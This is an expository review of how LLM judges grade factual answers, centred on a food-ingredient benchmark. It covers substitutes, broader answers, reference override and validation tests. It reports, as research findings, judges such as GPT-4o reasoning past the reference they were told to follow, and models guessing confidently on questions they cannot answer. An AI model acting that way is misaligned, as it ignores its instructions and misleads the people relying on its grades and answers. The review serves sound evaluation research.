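Whether substitutes should earn credit depends on what the score is meant to measure. The main argument for giving credit is that recipes vary, and a fixed label may not cover every version. Zhou and colleagues give the example of frico, an Italian dish for which Wikidata lists only "cheese". They consider mozzarella and feta valid answers. Labels can also be too vague. If Wikidata lists "oil" for a recipe that needs sesame oil, a strict grader would penalise a model for giving the more specific answer.

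The recipe study by Kvapil and Fajčík supports the same conclusion. Annotators compared 247 ingredients from generated recipes with 18 online recipes for each dish and found no adequate match for 8 of them. When the researchers added each missing ingredient to the search query, they found a recipe containing it every time. If 18 recipes can omit a real variation, a Wikidata label with one or two ingredients will omit many more.

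"Somebody uses it" can be a weak standard, because a search for a dish together with an ingredient will often find a recipe that combines them, however unusual. This is why FmLAMA's third ground requires an ingredient to be traditional or common. The rule on substitutes has no such requirement, so it accepts any ingredient that can replace a listed one, even if few cooks make the change.

A more basic objection is that saying turkey can replace beef in a dish implies that the dish normally contains beef. A model that answers "turkey" may have learned about cooking in general without having learned what this dish is made with. A replacement can also turn one dish into another. When Fatemi and colleagues asked GISMo to replace the beer in a recipe for beer bread, it suggested water. The recipe still seemed workable, but the program that rewrote it changed the title to "whole wheat bread". A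 grader that accepted "water" as an ingredient of beer bread because it can replace beer would be crediting knowledge of bread in general.

Giving credit for substitutes is particularly awkward in a study of cultural knowledge. Frico comes from Friuli, in north-east Italy, where cooks traditionally make it with Montasio cheese. A model that answers "feta", a Greek cheese, has probably learned little about the dish except that it needs cheese. Llama3 also seemed to guess based on a dish's country. Butter made up 45% of its wrong predictions for French dishes, and since butter can replace oil or lard in many French recipes, a lenient judge would mark some of those guesses correct.

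The choice of rules can greatly change a score, for example when the label is the one from the worked example (spaghetti, ground beef, onion, garlic and carrot) and a model predicts spaghetti, tomato, beef, pasta and turkey meat.

| Answers that earn credit | Accepted predictions | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Listed ingredients only | spaghetti | 0.2 |
| Also common ingredients missing from the label | + tomato | 0.4 |
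| Also broader terms | + beef, pasta | 0.8 |
| Also substitutes | + turkey meat | 1.0 |

The model got the perfect score at the bottom without mentioning onion, garlic or carrot. It earned credit twice for spaghetti and twice for beef. If each listed ingredient could earn credit only once, the model would get one point each for spaghetti, beef and tomato, and its score would be 0.6.

For FmLAMA's purpose, the case for crediting missing traditional ingredients is much stronger than the case for crediting substitutes. Many answers accepted as substitutes would also pass under a sensible rule for synonyms and broader or narrower terms. One example is "chicken" for chicken meat, which the evaluator on the sample screen accepted as a substitute. The rest are mostly answers like "turkey" for beef, which are evidence that a model knows what could plausibly go in a dish. A researcher who wants to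 measure this as well as knowledge of traditional ingredients could report the score with and without these answers. Zhou and colleagues do not break their scores down by the reason an answer was accepted, so it is unclear how much of Llama3's result came from substitutes.

A simple control would help separate knowledge of a dish from knowledge of its cuisine. The researcher could have the judge grade the model's predictions for one dish as if they were for another dish from the same country. If many of these mismatched predictions still passed, much of the score would come from general knowledge of the cuisine and from lenient grading.

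### Broader and narrower answers

An answer broader than the reference is true whenever the reference is true, but it may not be very informative. If a dish contains mozzarella, for example, it also contains cheese. A narrower answer adds detail that the reference can't confirm. The label "cheese" is consistent with mozzarella, feta and Montasio, but it doesn't show which of them belongs in the dish.

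Many grading rules accept narrower answers and reject broader ones. Chandak and colleagues, for example, required a response to contain at least as much information as the reference. Accepting narrower answers works well for trivia, where a model that gives a full date instead of a year has usually learned the date. It is riskier for food, where a model can guess a specific kind of cheese when the reference is just "cheese".

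Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026), in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, treat broader and narrower answers differently. In their grader, FactForm, a language model writes search queries from the question alone, a program retrieves passages from Wikipedia, and the model turns them into a short factual note. A judge then compares the answer with the references and labels it equivalent, more specific, coarser, partial or different.

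- An equivalent answer, or a more specific one that is consistent with a reference, gets 1 without reference to the note.
- For any other answer, the note decides. The score is 1 if the note supports the answer and 0 if it contradicts it.
- If the note doesn't settle the matter, a coarser answer gets 0.85 and a partial one 0.6. For a different answer, the judge relies on its own knowledge.

An answer that also contains a false statement about the subject of the question keeps a quarter of its score. The judge's overall estimate that the answer is correct makes up the last tenth of the final score.

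One question was where in Australia Dame Edna Everage, a comic stage character, comes from. The reference was Moonee Ponds, a suburb of Melbourne, and the answer was "Melbourne". A judge given only the reference scored the answer 0. FactForm classified it as coarser than the reference, found that the note supported it and scored it 0.98. The human annotators also considered it correct.

Feng and colleagues tested FactForm on 998 answers to trivia and search questions. People labelled 400 of them by looking up the facts. On correct answers, FactForm's score fell short of 1 by an average of 0.082, compared with 0.161 to 0.198 for three LLM judges that saw only the references. On wrong answers, it gave an average of 0.073, compared with 0.027 to 0.071 for the other judges. It therefore credited many correct answers that the other judges marked down, but it also gave slightly more credit to wrong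 ones. There is little evidence for its treatment of coarser answers, because only about 0.4% of answers were coarser than the reference with no help from the note, and replacing 0.85 with 0.75 or 1 made almost no difference to the overall error.

A loosely worded note can also mislead the judge. One system answered 9 when asked which number on the Beaufort wind scale means a gale, while the reference was 8. The retrieved note described gales as spanning forces 8 and 9, so FactForm scored the answer 0.98, though people marked it wrong. On answers the dataset's own labels marked correct, a plain correct-or-incorrect judge had a lower average error than FactForm (0.192 versus 0.244). Extra evidence is most useful when references are incomplete, as they are in FmLAMA. A note made from several recipes might have shown GPT-4o whether cooks make garganelli from flour, but nobody seems to have tested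 this method on food.

In-between verdicts are also less stable. Feng and colleagues ran four earlier versions of their grader twice on the same answers, up to 427 of them. Labels such as "coarser" and "partial" were among the least likely to match across the two runs, while verdicts of correct or incorrect were far more consistent. FmLAMA's "Maybe" is a similar label, so GPT-4o might change some of its verdicts on words like "meat" if it graded them again.

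### Related categories in citation records

Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, compared an LLM judge with a person on near matches of another kind. They asked three models with web search to write reference-list entries for 931 scientific papers, and checked nine fields in each entry, such as the title, year and page numbers. They used rules to grade about 94% of the fields before any judge saw them. The rules ignored differences in capitals and formatting and included a list of 141 names for 40 journals and conferences.

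The judge, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, labelled each remaining field "partially correct" if it overlapped meaningfully with the true value, "substituted" if it clearly came from another paper, and "fabricated" otherwise. One person then labelled 521 of the judge's fields by the same procedure and agreed with the judge on 80.4% of them, with a kappa of 0.67.

The judge was stricter in most of the disagreements. It rejected 60 fields that the person marked as partially correct, while the reverse happened 13 times. Over half of the 60 concerned the type of publication, where a model might write "misc" (BibTeX's label for miscellaneous items) for a journal article. The person treated this as imprecise, while the judge marked it as fabricated. They disagreed on 37 of the 39 such fields.

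The instructions probably caused much of this. The person followed a guideline that related publication types count as partial matches. The judge's criteria give examples of partial matches for authors, titles, years and several other fields, but none for publication types, so the judge seems to have compared the words themselves, and "misc" and "article" have nothing in common as words. GPT-4o similarly lacked a rule for "pasta" and "spaghetti", though its only example favoured rejection.

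Another 29 disagreements concerned DOIs, the permanent identifiers of papers. Rao and Callison-Burch say that these arose when a model gave the DOI of a preprint, an early public version, instead of the published paper. The judge labelled this substituted, while the human annotator labelled it partially correct. But only 16 fields in their cross-tabulation have that pair of labels, so this explains at most 16 of the 29 disagreements. Excluding publication types and DOIs raises agreement to 91.1% and kappa to 0.84, which suggests that the judge did well where the criteria were clear. Because there was only one human annotator, we can't tell how often two people would have agreed.

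These disagreements had almost no effect on the study's accuracy figures, because only the rules could mark a field correct and all three of Gemini's labels counted as errors. In FmLAMA, GPT-4o also decided whether an ingredient passed, so its mistakes could change the result.

### References with several levels of detail

Another remedy is to write the reference answer at several levels of detail. Feng and colleagues cite work by Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024) on evaluating answers this way. For the question about Dame Edna, the reference might list Moonee Ponds, Melbourne and the state of Victoria, from most to least specific. A grader could then record separately whether an answer is true and how precise it is.

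Wikidata, the source for FmLAMA, links many items to broader ones, which is how Zhou and colleagues found many of their dishes. A program could follow the same kind of link from spaghetti to pasta and label the answer "broader" without a judge. It would need a limit on how many links it follows, since a few more lead to "food", which is true of every dish.

The credit for a broader answer could depend on how many dishes it fits. Suppose 40% of a country's dishes contain meat and 10% contain beef (invented figures). A model that always answered "meat" would be right four times as often as one that always answered "beef", though neither would be using any information about the particular dish. If each correct answer earned 1 minus the share of dishes it fits, "beef" would earn 0.9, "meat" would earn 0.6, and "food", which fits every dish, would earn 0.

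## How do the judge's own false beliefs limit its grading?

A judge's false beliefs do the most harm when its prompt doesn't contain the correct answer, because it must then rely on its own knowledge. A model's "belief" here means the answer its weights lead it to give. Including a correct reference answer prevents much of this harm, even on questions the judge would have answered wrongly itself. But some judges, including GPT-4o, still reject answers that match the reference when the reference contradicts what they have learned.

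In the food study, Zhou and colleagues write that GPT-4o can partly simulate human evaluators, but that its hallucinations (false statements presented as fact) cast doubt on its grades. They discuss the problem briefly and do not measure how many grades it affected.

### Two ways a false belief can change a grade

A false belief can affect a grade when the judge uses its own knowledge to fill a gap in the reference label. FmLAMA's rule on missing traditional ingredients requires GPT-4o to do this, so the grade depends on what GPT-4o has learned, true or false. If it falsely believed that Kung Pao chicken usually contains shrimp, it would wrongly accept "shrimp", and if it had never learned that the dish contains chili, it would probably reject that correct answer.

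GPT-4o also has no way to mark a dish as unfamiliar. Even "Maybe" is a claim about how cooks make the dish, so GPT-4o has to give a verdict that implies knowledge of the dish even when it has no information about it. Such gaps in its knowledge might help explain why GPT-4o graded Russian dishes much more strictly than people did, but the study doesn't test this.

A false belief can also lead to reference override, where the judge grades by what it learned in training instead of by the label. For example, the label for Kung Pao chicken lists peanut. A judge that has learned to associate the dish with cashews might reject "peanut", even though FmLAMA's rules count every listed ingredient as correct. This is probably rarer than bad gap-filling in the food study, because the rules are clear on this point and most labels name real ingredients.

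### Testing judges with false references

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, measured how often judges override a reference answer. They took about 1,000 questions from each of NQ-Open (questions people typed into Google), PopQA (facts about well-known and obscure subjects) and SciQ (school science), and 452 from FreshQA, which includes facts that change over time. They replaced each correct reference with a false one.

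One question asks who won the award for best goalkeeper at the 2006 football World Cup, and the correct reference answer is Gianluigi Buffon. In a "random swap", a program replaced Buffon with another answer of the same type from the dataset, Joyce John II, who is not a footballer. In a "plausible swap", GPT-5 supplied a believable wrong answer, Jens Lehmann, who was Germany's goalkeeper. The researchers kept only plausible replacements that all 13 of their judges considered wrong.

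GPT-4o wrote two candidate answers to each question, one stating the original answer and one stating the replacement. Each judge graded both candidates against both references. The right verdict depends only on whether the two match, so if the reference is "Joyce John II", the judge should accept "Joyce John II" and reject "Buffon". For each kind of reference,

accuracy = ½ × (share of matching answers accepted + share of non-matching answers rejected)

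The researchers' main measure is the accuracy gap, which is the judge's accuracy with the original references minus its accuracy with the swapped ones. A judge that only compared the answer with the reference would have a gap of about zero.

With random swaps, GPT-4o's accuracy on SciQ fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, a drop of 48.7 points. Its accuracy fell by 37.3 points on NQ-Open, 32.8 on FreshQA and 27.1 on PopQA. GPT-5's accuracy fell by at most 2.8 points on any dataset.

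An accuracy of 49.8% looks like coin-flipping, but the separate acceptance rates show something else. The table gives them for random swaps on SciQ.

| Judge | Accepts a false answer that matches the reference (should be 100%) | Accepts a true answer that contradicts the reference (should be 0%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.0% | 14.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 32.1% | 18.8% |
| GPT-5 | 98.8% | 8.2% |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 30.3% | 57.9% |
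| Qwen-2.5 72B | 47.1% | 76.9% |
| Qwen3 30B | 14.7% | 16.1% |
| Qwen3 30B, reasoning version | 94.4% | 25.4% |
| Qwen3 4B, reasoning version | 92.7% | 76.0% |

When the reference was false, GPT-4o rejected nearly every answer, as if an answer had to be true and also match the reference, which was impossible. Llama-3.3 70B and Qwen-2.5 72B accepted more true answers that contradicted the reference than false answers that matched it, so their own knowledge often outweighed the reference. The small reasoning version of Qwen3 accepted most answers of both kinds, as if either truth or a match were enough. In factual probing, a judge like GPT-4o would understate the tested model's knowledge, while a judge like the small Qwen3 would overstate it.

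Random swaps are also much stranger than the errors in real datasets. For example, a volunteer is unlikely to list someone from outside football as the World Cup's best goalkeeper. Plausible swaps are closer to real mistakes, and GPT-4o's gap on them was 8.4 to 22.0 points. It still rejected 20% to 40% of answers that matched a plausible false reference.

The effect on a whole dataset depends on how many of its references are wrong. If 5% were wrong and the judge were 22 points less accurate on those questions, its overall accuracy would fall by 0.05 × 22, or 1.1 points. The effect would be much larger in a dataset that deliberately uses false facts, or one whose references are newer than the judge's training data.

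### When judges are most likely to override

Lee and colleagues found that whether a judge overrides the reference depends on how strongly the reference conflicts with what the judge has learned. For questions about people, they replaced the reference answer with one of the 50 people in PopQA whose Wikipedia pages had the most views, or one of the 50 with the fewest. For example, the reference for who played the Elephant Man changed from John Hurt to Dwayne Johnson. Every judge had a larger gap with the famous names. The researchers suggest that a judge has strong associations with a famous person, which make the conflict clearer, but may have learned too little about an obscure person to rule the name out.

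The gap was also larger for facts that never change than for facts that change quickly. A judge's training data probably contains many consistent statements of a permanent fact, but it may contain several answers to a question about a current record or office-holder. The ingredients of a traditional dish change slowly, so judges may be fairly prone to override a wrong food label, but nobody seems to have tested this by swapping the labels of dishes.

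Larger models were not consistently better. On NQ-Open with random swaps, the gap was 23.7 points for Qwen-2.5 7B and 30.4 for the 32B version. For Qwen3, it was 23.7 points at 4B and 28.9 at 30B. A larger model has usually learned more facts, so a false reference is more likely to contradict something it has learned.

These experiments mostly paired a judge's true beliefs with false references. The reverse case, a false belief with a true reference, matters more for ordinary grading. The researchers came close to testing it with a control. They took questions that each judge had answered differently from the dataset and used the judge's own answer as the swapped reference. On NQ-Open, the gap almost disappeared.

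Lee and colleagues take this as evidence that judges can follow the grading procedure when the reference agrees with their knowledge. But it also suggests that many false beliefs are weak. On these questions, the original reference contradicted the judge's answer. A judge that always favoured its own answer would have graded less accurately with that reference than with the other, but accuracy was nearly the same with both. Perhaps the judges were unsure of their answers, or recognised the correct one when they saw it. Some of the conflicts were also mild. In one, the dataset's word for the separation of church and state was "separationism", and GPT-4o's was "secularism".

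### Can instructions or reasoning prevent override?

The reasoning version of Qwen3 30B, which is trained to work through a problem before it answers, had a gap of 13.8 points on SciQ with random swaps, compared with 49.3 for the standard version. On NQ-Open, the gaps were 7.2 and 28.9 points. The benefit was smaller for Qwen3 4B, whose gap on SciQ fell only from 44.3 to 40.0.

Asking a standard model to reason had less consistent effects. The table shows GPT-4o's accuracy gap with random swaps under six grading prompts, where a smaller gap is better.

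| Prompt | NQ-Open | SciQ | PopQA | FreshQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 37.3 | 48.7 | 27.1 | 32.8 |
| Told to use only the reference | 22.5 | 34.1 | 18.5 | 21.5 |
| Worked examples with swapped references | 33.3 | 49.2 | 25.9 | 28.4 |
| Told to reason first | 40.3 | 66.2 | 15.7 | 35.0 |
| Majority vote over several reasoned verdicts | 42.7 | 65.4 | 16.7 | 39.6 |
| Prompt from Kamalloo and colleagues | 34.0 | 74.3 | 42.9 | 45.0 |

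Telling GPT-4o to reason first (chain-of-thought prompting) widened the gap on three of the four datasets. On SciQ the gap reached 66.2 points, so accuracy with swapped references was at most 33.8%. A judge that rejected every answer would have scored 50%, so GPT-4o must have accepted at least 32% of the true answers that contradicted the reference, compared with 14.5% under the standard prompt.

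The researchers read 50 cases in which reasoning had turned a right verdict into a wrong one. One question asked for Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*, and both the swapped reference and the answer were "Bing Russell". GPT-4o wrote in its reasoning that the reference was wrong and the correct answer was Shere Khan, then marked the match incorrect. In all 50 cases, the reasoning explicitly overrode the reference in this way. The researchers chose only cases that had got worse, so the sample shows how reasoning can cause an override, but not how often it does.

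With plausible swaps, chain-of-thought prompting reduced GPT-4o's gap on all four datasets, for example from 10.9 to 2.3 points on PopQA. It may still be worth using, since plausible errors are more like those in real datasets. The study doesn't explain why prompting a model to reason sometimes hurts when training it to reason helps. Perhaps the prompt, which asks GPT-4o to explain why an answer is correct or incorrect, leads it to recall facts about the question, while a model trained to reason more often returns to its instructions.

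The most effective prompt for random swaps warned the judge that the reference might differ from its own knowledge and instructed it to use only the reference. This cut GPT-4o's gap by 30% to 40%, but left it between 18.5 and 34.1 points. Worked examples helped little, even though they included the Joyce John II reference with the matching answer marked correct.

The prompt from Kamalloo and colleagues had the largest gap on three of the datasets. It does not define "correct", so a judge that rejects "Bing Russell" may be assessing whether the answer is true. Some apparent failures to follow this prompt may therefore come from its unclear instructions.

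### A different test of conflicting information

*Task Matters* (Sun, Bai and Dredze, 2025) examines how models handle a passage that contradicts what they have learned. A later version added OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and reported that its accuracy fell from 89.2% to 33.7%. That task was very different from judging, so the result may not conflict with GPT-5's good results as a judge.

The researchers first identified the answer a model consistently gave to a question, such as what caused the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars. They then showed it a passage that agreed with this answer, gave a believable alternative, or gave an absurd one. If the model attributed the grooves to a boulder from an asteroid impact, the believable alternative might be the pull of Mars's gravity, and the absurd one might be a dance party.

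GPT-5.2's accuracy fell to 33.7% on a task where it had to ignore the passage and answer from its own knowledge. A believable passage often led it away from its own answer, while an absurd one lowered accuracy only to 71.8%. This is the opposite of reference override, because the model relied too much on the text in its prompt. A judge that did the same would tend to follow a false reference.

In another task, which is closer to grading, the model had to answer only from the passage. GPT-5.2's accuracy was about 31 points lower with absurd passages than with passages that agreed with its own beliefs, the largest such difference among the six models tested. This is better evidence that a recent model may override the information in its prompt. But GPT-5.2 was answering multiple-choice questions about a passage, while GPT-5 was comparing two answers, so the results don't show that GPT-5.2 is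 the worse judge.

Sun and colleagues directly tested one judge, GPT-4o, but on only 50 answers. Its average kappa with the human graders was 0.79, compared with 0.90 between the humans. If each grader passed about half of the answers, GPT-4o would have disagreed with a human on roughly five answers on average, and the humans with each other on two or three, so the difference comes from very few verdicts.

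In one of these disagreements, the question was whether people can treat a toothache at home, and the reference answer was "Yes". The graded answer said that they usually can, but it repeated an absurd passage's advice to use sandpaper and motor oil. GPT-4o marked it incorrect because the advice was dangerous. GPT-4o failed to follow the grading instructions, but few people would want a judge to ignore such advice in every setting.

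The researchers suggest that stronger models may make this bias in judges worse. Their evidence is indirect because they did not test GPT-5.2 as a judge, and the steepest fall they cite came from following the prompt too closely. GPT-5's small accuracy gaps are more direct evidence, and they suggest the opposite.

### When the reference is wrong

Lee and colleagues count every departure from the reference as an error because they are testing whether judges follow instructions. For a researcher who wants to know which facts a model holds, a departure can be correct. If Wikidata lists only chicken meat as an ingredient of soy sauce chicken, a judge that accepts "soy sauce" gives a more accurate result than one that rejects it because it isn't listed.

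References can also be wrong. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) checked 40 reference answers that GPT-4 had written for mathematics and reasoning questions in MT-Bench, a widely used test of chat models. Fifteen of the 40 (37.5%) had a wrong final answer or reached the right one by invalid reasoning. A judge that followed these references would repeat many of GPT-4's mistakes.

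Whether override improves a set of grades depends on whether the references or the judge's beliefs contain more errors. Suppose the reference is wrong on a share e of questions, the judge's belief is wrong on a share b, and the two kinds of error are unrelated. A judge that always preferred its own belief would correct the reference on e(1 − b) of the questions and spoil a correct reference on b(1 − e). Override therefore helps only if

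e(1 − b) > b(1 − e), which simplifies to e > b

If 5% of references and 10% of the judge's beliefs were wrong, a judge that overrode the reference whenever it disagreed would correct 45 references in every 1,000 and replace 95 correct ones with wrong answers. With references as poor as those in MT-Bench, a good judge could improve the grades this way. Overriding only on strong grounds would work better, provided the judge's confidence was a good guide to whether it was right.

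FmLAMA's food labels are short, so they must often omit ingredients, but they probably list wrong ones much less often. The instructions should therefore tell the judge that the label is final on the ingredients it lists but may be incomplete. FmLAMA's three grounds for accepting an ingredient already imply this, but the prompt never states it directly. For a trivia question with one carefully checked answer, the instructions should tell the judge that the reference is final.

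The judge could also grade by the reference answer and separately flag any reference it considers wrong, so that a person can check it. This keeps the judge's useful objections without letting its false beliefs change the score.

### Questions the judge cannot answer

Krumdick and colleagues also tested how judges grade answers to questions that are too hard for them. Financial professionals wrote 160 questions with full answers, and the researchers added the 40 MT-Bench questions with corrected reference answers. Six models answered all 200 questions, and three people graded each of the 1,200 responses. Five of these models then acted as judges, so the researchers could compare how well a model graded answers to a question with whether it could answer that question itself.

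Without a correct reference, LLM judges agreed closely with the experts only on questions they could answer themselves. In one test, GPT-4o picked the correct response from a pair. On questions it had answered wrongly, its kappa with the experts was 0.86 when it had a human-written reference and 0.16 when it used its own wrong answer as the reference. *Reference-Guided Verdict* (2024) had already reported that models could accurately grade answers to questions they had answered wrongly if they had a reference answer.

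The quality of the reference mattered even on easier questions. The table shows agreement with the experts on questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly.

| Reference given to the judge | Kappa with experts |
|---|---|
| Written by a person | 0.69 |
| Written by GPT-4o and checked by people | 0.61 |
| Taken from an unrelated question | 0.50 |
| None | 0.46 |
| Deliberately wrong | 0.21 |

A wrong reference was much worse than none, so the judges must have followed it fairly often. This fits the finding that judges override the reference most when they have strong beliefs, since few models would have strong beliefs about the right accounting treatment of a telephone lease. A human-written reference also helped more than a larger model did, as Qwen 2.5 7B could grade better with one than GPT-4o could without one.

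The advantage of human references may be somewhat overstated. The human graders saw the same references, so a judge that also saw them would share any unusual choices in them about what counts as correct. But this can't easily explain a fall from 0.86 to 0.16.

Gap-filling in FmLAMA has the same weakness as grading without a reference, because the label gives little evidence about ingredients it doesn't list. Most of the errors that Chandak and colleagues found in reference-free judging were false acceptances, so gap-filling might also tend to raise scores. But GPT-4o's average scores were mostly lower than the human ones, so any such effect must have been smaller than whatever made GPT-4o stricter than the human judges.

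Newer models still often guess when they don't know the answer. The testing firm Artificial Analysis reported in November 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra guessed on 59% of the questions it could not answer correctly. In October it had reported rates of 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Guessing matters more when the judge fills gaps than when it matches answers, because filling a gap requires it to recall a fact about the dish, while for matching it has the reference in its prompt.

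These rates come from questions that models answered directly, so they don't predict how often a judge would give a wrong grade. But they are a reason to let a judge answer "unknown" when it lacks the knowledge to grade an ingredient. A person could grade those cases, or a program could retrieve a recipe and prompt the judge again. The option would be less useful with a model that seldom answers "unknown" when it should.

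### Errors that the judge shares with the tested model

A judge's false beliefs do the most damage when the tested model shares them. If the model gives a false answer that the judge also believes, and the judge has no reference answer to check it against, the judge is likely to mark it correct, and the error is scored as knowledge. If their false beliefs differ, the judge will usually reject the model's wrong answer, even if for the wrong reason.

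Suppose a judge passes every correct answer and also passes a share s of the wrong ones because it has the same false beliefs. A model with a true accuracy of A would then get a score of

A + (1 − A) × s

Suppose two models each answer 80% of questions correctly, but the judge shares 30% of one model's errors and 10% of the other's. If the judge marks those shared errors as correct, the models will score 86% and 82%. The difference arises only because one model's mistakes are more like the judge's. This bias could favour models from the judge's own developer or models trained on similar text.

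In the food study, the judge and the tested model came from different companies, which probably helps, but both will have learned about food largely from public text, including some of the same recipes and mistakes. A judge can fairly easily reject an absurd prediction, such as coffee in a Chinese dish, but a believable local ingredient is harder to reject. Zhou and colleagues give Chinese wine in mapo tofu, a spicy tofu dish, as an example of this kind of mistake. Some recipes do include Shaoxing wine, though, so only a check against recipes could show whether a judge that accepted it was repeating Llama3's error or recognising a real variation.

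*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared the errors of three LLM judges with those of "decision models", another kind of automatic grader. One decision model, Jev Noul, made 92 errors on HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions. On these items, the LLM judges gave the same wrong verdict 55.8% of the time, compared with the 27.5% expected if the errors were unrelated. This shows that different systems can share many more errors than chance would produce, although the study compared judges only with each other, not with a tested model.

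Some of these shared errors may be mistakes in the human labels. If several judges independently reach the right verdict and the human label is wrong, the judges will all appear to have made the same error. Rechecking the items on which every judge disagreed with the label would show how often this happened.

Adding more judges helps only if their errors differ. Their errors differed on the QAMPARI list items, where a majority vote removed many mistakes. But on 84 errors that a decision model made with high confidence, the combined verdict of the three LLM judges matched the model's wrong answer 73 times. In such cases, a vote makes a false verdict look better supported without making it more likely to be true.

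## How can a researcher test whether a judge may replace people, and correct its scores?

To test a judge, a researcher can have at least three people grade a sample of the answers it graded, then check whether the judge agrees with them about as well as they agree with each other. A judge that passes may still give scores that are too high or too low. The researcher can use the same human verdicts to estimate and correct that error, but the corrected scores can still be misleading if the judge makes more mistakes on some models or countries than on others.

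### Choosing and grading the sample

The sample should be a random selection of the answers the judge will grade. If the study compares countries or models, each one needs its own random sample, because a pooled sample would contain very few answers from the smaller groups. For example, 100 dishes drawn at random from FmLAMA's 1,549 would include one or two from Greece.

The human graders should not see the judge's verdicts, each other's verdicts or the name of the tested model, and they should have the same instructions and information as the judge. The researcher should choose the judge's prompt before comparing the judge with people, or test the prompt on answers that weren't used to choose it. Someone who tries ten prompts on 50 answers and keeps the one that agrees best with people has partly fitted the prompt to those 50 answers, so agreement on new answers will probably be lower.

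Next, the researcher should compare the verdicts answer by answer and count false acceptances and false rejections separately for each group and each type of answer. In a food study, the types might be exact matches, synonyms, substitutes and missing ingredients. Finally, the researcher should decide whether the judge is good enough, preferably by a rule chosen in advance.

### The Alternative Annotator Test

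Kappa and correlation have no agreed pass mark. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a test that does have one. It compares the judge with each human annotator in turn:

1. Leave out one annotator.
2. For each item, find the share of the remaining annotators who agree with the judge, and the share who agree with the annotator left out.
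3. Calculate two figures. The judge's figure is the share of items on which it did at least as well as the annotator left out. The annotator's figure is the share on which that person did at least as well as the judge. Ties count towards both.
4. Test whether the judge's figure is significantly higher than the annotator's figure minus an allowance, ε (epsilon). If it is, the judge "wins" against that annotator.
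5. Repeat this for every annotator. The winning rate, ω (omega), is the share of annotators the judge wins against, and the judge passes if ω is at least 0.5.

The allowance is included because a judge is cheaper than a person, so it may be worth using even if it is slightly worse. Calderon and colleagues suggest an allowance of 0.2 for expert annotators, 0.15 for skilled workers such as trained students, and 0.1 for crowd workers. Step 4 uses a paired t-test, with a correction for running several tests at once.

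With three annotators and two possible verdicts, the test is a simple count. When one annotator is left out and the other two disagree, any verdict matches exactly one of them, so the judge and the left-out annotator tie. The judge does worse than the left-out annotator only when it contradicts all three people, and better only when that annotator disagrees with the judge and both other annotators.

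Suppose that, out of 100 answers, the judge contradicts all three people on 8, and one annotator stands alone on 6. The judge's figure is 0.92 and the annotator's is 0.94. With ε at 0.1, the test statistic is

t = (0.02 − 0.10) ÷ (0.375 ÷ √100) = −2.13

where 0.375 is the standard deviation of the item-by-item differences. The p-value is about 0.02, which is low enough for a win if the results for the other two annotators are similar. With no allowance, the judge would lose.

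The result therefore depends heavily on ε. When Calderon and colleagues varied it, nearly every model failed on nearly every dataset with ε below 0.05, and nearly every model passed with ε above 0.3. A researcher who chose ε after seeing the results could often get the answer they wanted.

The test also does not account for the direction of the judge's errors. If all eight contradictions in the example were false rejections, they would lower the tested model's score by eight points. If four were false acceptances, they would cancel out the other four. The test result would be the same in both cases, so a judge can pass and still be biased.

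Calderon and colleagues recommend at least three annotators, because two can't form a majority. They found that 50 to 100 items were usually enough with ε at 0.2, while an ε of 0.1 typically required 100 to 150. They tested six models on ten datasets, none of which was a factual probe. With a basic prompt, GPT-4o, the judge in the food study, passed on six of the ten datasets.

A judge can also pass on one part of a task and fail on another. On a set of skin lesion images, the models passed when judging colour but did poorly when judging shape, such as whether a lesion was symmetrical. Calderon and colleagues therefore advise testing each aspect and each domain separately and reporting how many of these tests the judge passed.

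Another problem arises when nearly all the verdicts are the same. In a dataset of summaries, people gave the top score for consistency 89% of the time. The small model Mistral 7B also gave mostly top scores and passed the test on this aspect, even though its scores across the whole dataset had a correlation of only 0.12 with the human scores. Similarly, a judge that accepts almost everything might pass the test on a dataset where almost every answer is correct. Calderon and colleagues suggest giving rare labels more weight in such cases.

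### An example with 50 items

Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026) used the test on two judges in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, a study of how language models work internally. In one task, the judge read a sentence and chose which of five descriptions best explained why a neuron, a small unit inside a model, had responded to it. In the other, it chose the better of two descriptions. Three graduate students did 50 items of each task, and ε was 0.15.

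| Task | Judge | Judge's average figure | Annotators' average figure | ω |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose one of five descriptions | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 0.89 | 0.81 | 2/3 |
| Choose the better of two | Gemini-3-Flash | 0.897 | 0.885 | 3/3 |

Both judges passed, but the one with the larger lead over people had the lower winning rate (ω). This can happen because ω counts wins regardless of their size, and with three annotators it can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. On the first task, the judge would have failed with one more loss. Calderon and colleagues recommend using ω only to decide whether a judge passes, and comparing judges by their average figure.

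The result is reasonable evidence for using these judges on these tasks, but it provides little evidence about grading facts. Avrahamy and colleagues also do not report how well the three students agreed with each other, and that agreement affects how strongly a pass supports using a judge.

### Matching people who disagree with each other

If people often disagree with each other, a judge can match them as well as they match each other and still make many mistakes. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues, 2026) studied how 14 models responded when a user disputed their answer. The judge, Llama 3.3 70B, labelled each reply as maintaining, modifying, abandoning or replacing the model's original claim. One expert labelled 320 of the replies, and a second labelled 100 of those without seeing the other labels.

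The judge's kappa with the first expert was 0.52, close to the two experts' kappa of 0.54 with each other. Alnasser and colleagues reasonably take this to mean that the four labels are hard for anyone to tell apart. But the judge also has a serious weakness that the similar kappas don't show. When the two experts agreed on a reply's label, the judge gave that label only 44.9% of the time, even though these should have been the easier cases.

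The figures are also hard to reconcile. The experts agreed on 69 of the 100 replies, and the judge matched them on 31 of those. Even if it had also matched the first expert on all 31 replies where the experts disagreed, it would have matched that expert on only 62 of the 100. To reach the reported 70.9% on all 320 replies, it would need to have matched on at least 75% of the other 220. That gap is unlikely if the 100 replies are a representative sample, so one of the figures may be wrong.

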